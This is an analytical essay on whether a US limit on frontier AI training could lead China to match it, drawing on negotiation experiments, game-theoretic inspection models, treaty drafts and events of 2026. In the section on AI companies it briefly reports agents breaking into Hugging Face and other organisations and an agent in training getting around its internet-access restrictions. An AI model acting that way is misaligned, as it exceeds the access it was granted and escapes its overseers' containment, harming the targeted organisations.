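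### An experiment with three kinds of negotiation

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the argument with 500 people in a Munich laboratory (*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, 2021). Groups of four played for money, and each player could invest in a common project. For every unit invested, the project returned between 0.4 and 0.8 to each player, depending on the player, and 2.2 to the group in total. Investing therefore lost money for the investor but made money for the group. Players also started with different amounts of money.

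Players first chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals. Some groups negotiated individual pledges, as in the Paris Agreement. Others tried to agree on a separate amount for each player, as in the early Kyoto talks, and any participant could veto the deal. The remaining groups negotiated one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part, so nobody could be committed to more than they had proposed.

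The table shows investments as a share of the amount that would have been best for the group:

| What players negotiated | Joined the talks (enforced version) | Investment when agreements were enforced | Investment when they were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each player | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The separate amounts did badly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in an agreement. A single minimum without enforcement did slightly better than either of the other methods with enforcement.

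When all four players had identical endowments and benefits, the common minimum lost its advantage over separate amounts. Investment was 57% with the common minimum and 58% with separate amounts, because equal shares were already an obvious solution. The common minimum seems to help mainly by giving unequal parties a simple number to agree on. That is encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which are very unequal.

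The players weren't rivals, though, and nobody had to move first. Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that the results may not carry over to real negotiations. They also note that the lowest-proposal rule lets the most reluctant country hold everyone back, so they suggest starting with a club of willing countries. An AI agreement can't easily start that way if China is the reluctant country.

### Would dearer compute make developers more careful?

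A tax might slow training but also leave developers with less to spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rivals who buy compute and split it between performance, which raises their chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster.

Three numbers determine the effect when the rivals are identical. α measures how fast safety improves with compute spent on it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. More expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if

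θ > α/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both of a developer's compute budgets multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). When θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%, so a tax that shrinks both budgets makes the race safer. When θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%, so the tax makes the race more dangerous. Most supporters of pacing believe that safety gets much harder as models improve, which corresponds to a high θ, but nobody has measured θ.

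A tax in one country raises the price for only one side, and the model's results for that case are less reassuring. Jensen and colleagues find that a small advantage for one developer can reduce safety, because its rival cuts corners to catch up, while an overwhelming advantage increases safety. When θ is fairly high, helping the laggard is worse than helping the leader. They studied subsidies, but a tax on American developers alone would narrow the gap in much the same way. They solved the model numerically for many sets of values rather than proving the results in general, and each developer in the model decides only once.

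In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A training tax could include such a discount, for instance by refunding half the tax to developers who pass. That would give them a reason to spend on safety even if their total compute budgets fell.

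Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which a regulator would help laboratories share compute, data and research, charge them for the extra expected harm from moving faster, and spend the money on alignment. If too much of the funded research also made models more capable, more deals wouldn't fix the problem. Kapelko admits that national programmes in the United States and China could bypass the regulator, and that there is no accepted way to measure the harm the fee is based on. The scheme is therefore better suited to companies within one country than to bringing in a rival state.

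### What would a price offer other countries?

A tax on training would give foreign governments revenue, which a ban would not. With a border charge, a government that refuses to tax its developers lets another country collect some of the money. But the sums are too small to change Chinese policy. A tax of $500 million on each of ten runs a year would raise $5 billion, far less than either government would pay for a lead in AI. A government that came to rely on the money would also have a reason to want the training to continue.

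The bigger advantage of a price is probably that a country can phase it in. It can start at $0.05 and raise the rate as others join, whereas a ban imposes most of the sacrifice at once. This fits Osgood's method of taking small steps that invite a response. A low rate would do little to reduce danger, but it would require companies to meter their training and keep records. Inspectors would need the same records to enforce a cap later.

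Two countries' published tax rates on training are easier to compare than their safety rules. But a government can tax its developers and return the money through subsidies or cheap electricity, leaving the official rate unchanged. If the state runs the laboratory, the tax only moves money from one ministry to another.

A price also does little to restrain a government that wants to race. In Gan's game, a follower that taxed its own developers would still gain just as much by racing against a paused leader, because it would keep the revenue. It could even tax private companies and spend the revenue on a national programme. A price would therefore help governments that already want less training agree on how much less, but it would give an unwilling government little reason to join them.

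## Could the agreement that others are asked to join hold?

If China expects an agreement on frontier training to collapse, it has no reason to join, whatever the United States has done first. With Gan's original payoffs and no inspections, both countries would sign and then race in secret. China's payoff would be 1.0, the same as in an open race, minus whatever it had spent on the agreement. An American first step can lead to a lasting agreement only if each country can catch the other cheating in time, on terms both would accept.

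### A ban or a managed slowdown?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes draft text for a ban. Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Many existing models exceed the limit, so the draft caps their further training at 10^23 FLOP.

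To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work operators reported. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, because training requires much faster connections than serving customers does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

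The team thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, so finding small clusters would depend heavily on each government policing its own territory.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods and chips. The team cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^24 FLOP does now. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but interviewing them would give much weaker evidence of compliance than counting chips does.

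The United States and China would initially run the agreement together, each with a veto over changes, so neither could loosen the limits alone. The ban might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. The team admits that the political will doesn't exist yet, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The chip register could also begin with the largest data centres, though this would give governments more time to hide the rest.

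Plan A, a detailed scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would slow AI development before pausing it. The project recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when their systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Research on aligning and controlling AI continues under Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts the plan with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause.

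*Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains how the two countries would check on each other. Each would move its chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other's auditors could check that monitoring equipment was in place and working. Auditors at chip factories would follow new chips to the same sites. The equipment would take one or two years to get ready. The United States could then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips.

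A secret programme with the other 1.5% of a country's chips would have 3% of the compute that Gan's full-speed racer spends on capability research, but under the square-root rule it would progress at about 17% of the racer's speed. The same percentage would also reassure China less than the United States, because on Parrack's nine-to-one figure, 1.5% of American compute equals more than 13% of China's.

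The two plans differ mainly on when to stop. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because checking for new training is easier than checking what an existing model is doing. Once models can automate AI research, inspectors have to do both. Plan A would stop later so that safety researchers can work with more capable models, even though inspection would be harder. It also requires less of each country at first, which may make it easier to sign. But by the time its pause begins, both countries would have more chips and better models, so either could probably break out of the agreement faster.

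### How much inspection is enough?

Inspection has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries still gain by joining. Gan adds inspectors to the pause-or-race game to work out when inspection can meet both conditions.

Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month. Let w be the response window, the number of months the other country has to restart before the cheater overtakes it. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater discovered in time ends up in an open race and gets 1.0, while one that escapes discovery gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay if

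3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319.

Monitoring costs each country 27m in Gan's example. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement can hold only if some value of m satisfies

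0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27.

At the start, any detection rate between 0.0319 and 0.0556 findings a month will work. At the minimum rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the highest rate either country would accept.

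The figure of 27 isn't an estimate of what real inspections would cost. With a figure above 47, the agreement would fail on the first day. Even when the agreement can hold, both countries will cheat if each expects the other to.

Deterrence also depends on the victim restarting once it discovers the cheating. In this example it would restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and staying paused only 0.6. A country that feared a joint race enough would stay paused, as in the game of chicken, and then no amount of inspection would deter its rival. This happens when Gan uses the risks from the simulations, an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3% if both pause for three years. The agreement can't hold for the first six months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the threat to restart is believable, but the agreement still lasts only until month 10.4.

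If a full-speed programme carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement still fails almost immediately, because countries gain so little from cooperating. Their threat to restart isn't believable if they fear the risk too much, but if they fear it too little, they have no reason to pay for inspectors.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan concludes that "agreements have a clock" because the later a secret programme starts, the less time it takes to catch up. A pause stops frontier training but not the delivery of new chips, and in Gan's model compute doubles every six months. A programme that starts later therefore has more chips, while the gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same.

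| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

By month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would be so burdensome that each country would prefer an open race, worth 1.0. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the window falls below 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. If the victim of cheating needs two months to restart its programme, that point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

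Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, while halving it lets the agreement hold through month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan suggests extending an agreement by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can then hold until month 25.5. Slowing the growth of compute would address the cause more directly, and the MIRI draft lets the United States and China cap annual chip production for this purpose.

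The clock matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since the cheating follower in Gan's simulation still finishes second.

### What a first step does to the window

The window is shorter when the follower relies less on the leader's work. If the two countries are level, a secret programme takes the lead at once, so the window depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive.

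| Position when the pause begins | Response window at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, none from diffusion | 6.0 months | Never |
| Six months behind, equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never |
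| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |

The compute-based estimate is that China would take eight or nine months to catch up if the United States halted training. This is closest to the second row, where an agreement could last roughly eight months.

A unilateral halt uses up the same window before the agreement begins, because each month that the United States stops alone brings China a month closer to catching up. If China starts 12 months from catching up, a halt of a little over five months leaves less than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. With monitoring at half the cost, the halt could last about eight and a half months. A long slowdown has a similar effect. In the earlier worked example, a leader that drops to half speed eventually has about seven months left, which is barely enough for the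 agreement.

US concessions that make China more willing to sign an agreement could also make it less likely to last. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. On Gan's figures, Washington would have a further reason to object, because letting China catch up makes cheating harder to respond to in time.

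A first step that makes inspection cheaper avoids this problem. The United States could register its own chips and test monitoring equipment in its own data centres without giving up any of its lead. If that halved the cost of monitoring, it would even make an agreement possible with a follower six months behind with equal compute.

### When inspectors learn too much

The 27m in Gan's example covers only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency that proves a country is complying can also threaten its security, so rivals often prefer to go without an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the challenges of checking compliance with an AI agreement.

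The MIRI draft would move chips into declared sites and describes it as an advantage that the chips would be easier to disable if their owner broke the agreement. The owner may see the declared sites as a list of targets. Inspectors would also review the code and data for every training run above 10^22 FLOP. They couldn't take storage devices away, but they could remember a useful method. If Chinese inspectors learned enough this way, AI methods would spread more and the United States would have less time to respond to cheating.

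We can add the loss of secrets to Gan's inequality. Suppose a country would lose secrets it values at v, no matter how often inspectors visit. It joins only if 27m + v is no more than 1.5. At the start of the pause, 27m is 0.86 at the minimum level of monitoring, so v can be at most 0.64. That limit falls to 0.30 after a year and about 0.04 after 18 months. Even a modest fear of espionage could therefore end the agreement months earlier than Gan calculates.

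Less intrusive methods would help but aren't ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, but only if governments let them into data centres. Devices on the chips could eventually report the chips' location remotely. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop devices that could withstand tampering by a capable government, and in the meantime they would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence sites. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but it means less thorough checks in the places where each country most suspects the other.

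### How would it end?

A government also wants to know how it could leave the agreement. Finke examined the exit terms of arms and environmental treaties and found no criteria for ending a treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms allowed a country to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

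An AI agreement needs a rule for when to raise its compute limit, and Finke finds problems with every candidate:

- A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race.
- A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.
- A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not accept its judgment.

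Finke recommends a limit that would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw on four months' notice, which is roughly how long an outsider might take to build a frontier data centre.

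Five years is a long first term if the time to respond is shrinking. In Gan's baseline example, the agreement would stop being worthwhile less than a third of the way through. A one-year term would fit better because the countries could choose to renew it only if monitoring was still affordable, but developers would always have a restart to prepare for. The four months' notice would give little advantage to a country that began preparing only after giving it, because its rival could start on the same day. But a country that had prepared in secret first, as the Soviet Union did before its 1961 nuclear tests, would already be ahead.

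## Has restraint by one side been matched in 2026?

As of early December 2026, no country limits frontier training by law, though several make developers assess and report the dangers of their models. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. But a company that meets these duties can train as large a model as it likes. California's law on frontier models also requires safety plans and incident reports. China makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, which controls what the public can use more than what laboratories train.

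The US government has moved away from restraint. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes some national security measures. So no state has yet acted first, and the evidence from 2026 is indirect. It comes from a bill in Congress, companies that slowed down voluntarily, and statements by American and Chinese officials about slowing down.

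### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is operating.

The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a figure the head of the department would adjust every year. During the pause, developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. A cap on pre-training alone would still let developers fine-tune existing systems.

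The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, which could take years. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A pause that long would far exceed the eight to twelve months China might need to catch up with the United States if it paused.

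Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it. The permanent ban covers AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, also covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Some current models arguably have these characteristics already, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how the department interpreted "precursor."

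Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets involved, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill addresses other countries mostly through diplomacy. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary adds export controls and coordination with allies, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. A foreign company distributing an advanced model in the United States would presumably need authorisation too, but a Chinese laboratory with no American customers would face only the export controls.

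The American pause would end when the department was ready, whatever China did. The bill therefore combines a limit that doesn't depend on China with an instruction to negotiate. With Gan's original payoffs, a follower would respond to such a limit by racing, and American negotiators would already have given up what China most wanted. They could still offer to relax the export controls, or to extend the pause if China adopted one. The bill would be a better bargaining tool if it included either offer.

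According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He responded that no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. It was still in committee in early November. Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

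In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders demanded a pause. He plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that Sanders will then have a Senate majority behind him. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so an American limit before then would probably need his consent.

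### Did AI companies match one another?

AI companies face a small version of the same problem, since a company that slows down gives its rivals time to catch up.

OpenAI paused first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic took similar steps that month, halting cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic may not have been reciprocating, since it had just disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Both companies had good reasons to pause and check their systems, whatever the other did.

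The clearest match came in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. But outside evaluators don't slow training, so neither company had promised to give up much of its competitive position.

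Anthropic then took a step towards carrying out its promise by agreeing in October to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that METR published its findings in November, including that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That information is useful to rivals and regulators, and companies don't usually volunteer it.

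OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice later in September. After an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate tools. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. Its rivals kept releasing models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic released two models on 9 November. These releases suggest that rivals didn't match OpenAI's pause, but they don't prove it, because a company may finish training a model long before releasing it.

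### Six weeks and 14 days

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had postponed one training run and was still selling its existing models, although some reports described these measures as a halt to development.

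Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If those fixes make its models harder to steal, the delay may have shortened its lead over China by less than six weeks.

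Anthropic's delay gave rivals only a weak signal of how much it was willing to lose. Nobody outside the company could see the delay happen. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic set the original date, chose the new one and will decide when its safety work is good enough. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in documents filed for its stock market listing in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, though an addition to major stock indexes may partly explain why.

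According to the same commentary, Anthropic had promised in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, so one refusal was enough to release it. The November delay didn't depend on anyone else, so it went ahead, but it gave competitors no incentive to slow down too.

Under its other new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the wait.

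Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point he fears. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the real delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

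If only American companies had to wait, the longer wait could use up most of their lead over China. In Gan's simulations, a stricter rule that let the leader use only older models for research backfired when a follower was racing. A wait of two or three months is much milder, but the result is a reason to want China under the same rule.

Amodei's essay also proposed mandatory risk assessments before training, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. In comments quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Competitors and officials in Beijing can see both that lobbying record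 and Anthropic's decision in February to drop its earlier promise to pause.

On the day of the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. They wanted shared standards so that caution wouldn't put a company "at a competitive disadvantage" (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Their position resembles that of the regulated industries DeSombre describes, which want their rivals to face the same rule. The next day Amazon released a large new open-weight model.

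| First step | What rivals did | Was it a match? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Anthropic paused some training environments | Similar steps, but Anthropic had its own incidents |
| Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, September | OpenAI promised the same | Yes, as a promise |
| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models, September | Google and Anthropic released new models in the following weeks | No visible match |
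| Anthropic delays a training run, November | OpenAI's leaders called for shared standards, and Amazon released a model | No visible match in the first few days |

The companies matched a commitment that didn't slow them down, but not the steps that could make them lose their position. In the arms cases, too, the value of what the other side had to give up mattered most. Four cases in four months are suggestive at best.

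### Why companies are a poor guide to states

Altman can ask Congress for a rule that binds Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, and a company that expects such a rule loses less by acting early. The United States and China, however, have no higher authority that could impose a rule on them both.

Companies also compete for the same staff. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier for it to work, which encourages everyone else to race too. The method also wouldn't work well between states. A Chinese researcher who prefers American safety rules can't easily move to the United States, and the Chinese government wouldn't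 necessarily regret losing a critic.

In other ways, companies may find it harder than states to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to, while governments are free to sign treaties. Investors can also sell a company's shares within minutes of an announced delay. So one shouldn't infer from Google's releases or Altman's pledge whether China would ignore an American limit or match it.

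### What Beijing and Washington said about slowing down

Beijing's official response to the September debate was general. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI", and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interests. Qi's article quotes Guo, along with Chinese experts who are much blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, thought the talk of slowing down was a way to pressure China and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called such talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

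Ma's prediction was too strong. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work within two weeks, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. But he could reply that both companies decided for themselves when to start and stop, and that neither pause limited the American industry as a whole.

The article also cites Stanford's estimate that the best American models are only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese ones. A reader in Beijing who accepts that figure will see an American slowdown as an attempt to hold on to a shrinking advantage. ChinaTalk's estimate of a six- or seven-month gap suggests a more comfortable American lead. The two estimates measure different things, but which one a reader relies on affects how generous an American offer would look.

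Guo and the experts were responding mainly to a company executive's essay that also called for tighter controls on China. For Beijing, this was about the least attractive version of the idea. We can't tell from their answers how China would respond if the US government imposed a limit on its own companies and offered to extend it in return for a Chinese one.

The White House never made such an offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A week later he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, which promised to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors.

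Trump's language was a little softer at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he said AI had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. Chinese officials who suspect that American talk of restraint is about winning could find support for that view in Trump's speeches.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

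The two governments did agree to keep talking. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, but it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both countries had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China's statement referred to an AI dialogue.

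An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, which is a practical concern after a summer in which American companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. The channel wouldn't require either country to train less. Some people have compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. That hotline came weeks before the two governments agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but after years of negotiations about nuclear tests and after both had stopped testing for a time.

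In November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that understanding. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers far more decisions, but without a text it is unclear which ones or how much human involvement is enough.

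The understanding also concerns how armies use AI systems, so both countries could comply with it and still train the most capable models they can. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that China's military wants AI because it speeds up decisions. That gives commanders a motive to reduce the human role to a formality, and neither government has announced a way to check whether they do.

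Neither government announced anything in September or November that commits it to slowing AI development. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, had called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would have gone much further.

A real test would need one government to limit its own laboratories while the other could still choose what to do. Even then, a Chinese limit that followed an American one might have a different cause, such as an accident in China or the security concerns that Sheehan expects to guide both governments anyway. The dialogue could make such a test easier to interpret if Chinese officials used it to say, before Washington acted, what they would do in return for an American limit. Others could later compare that promise with what China did.
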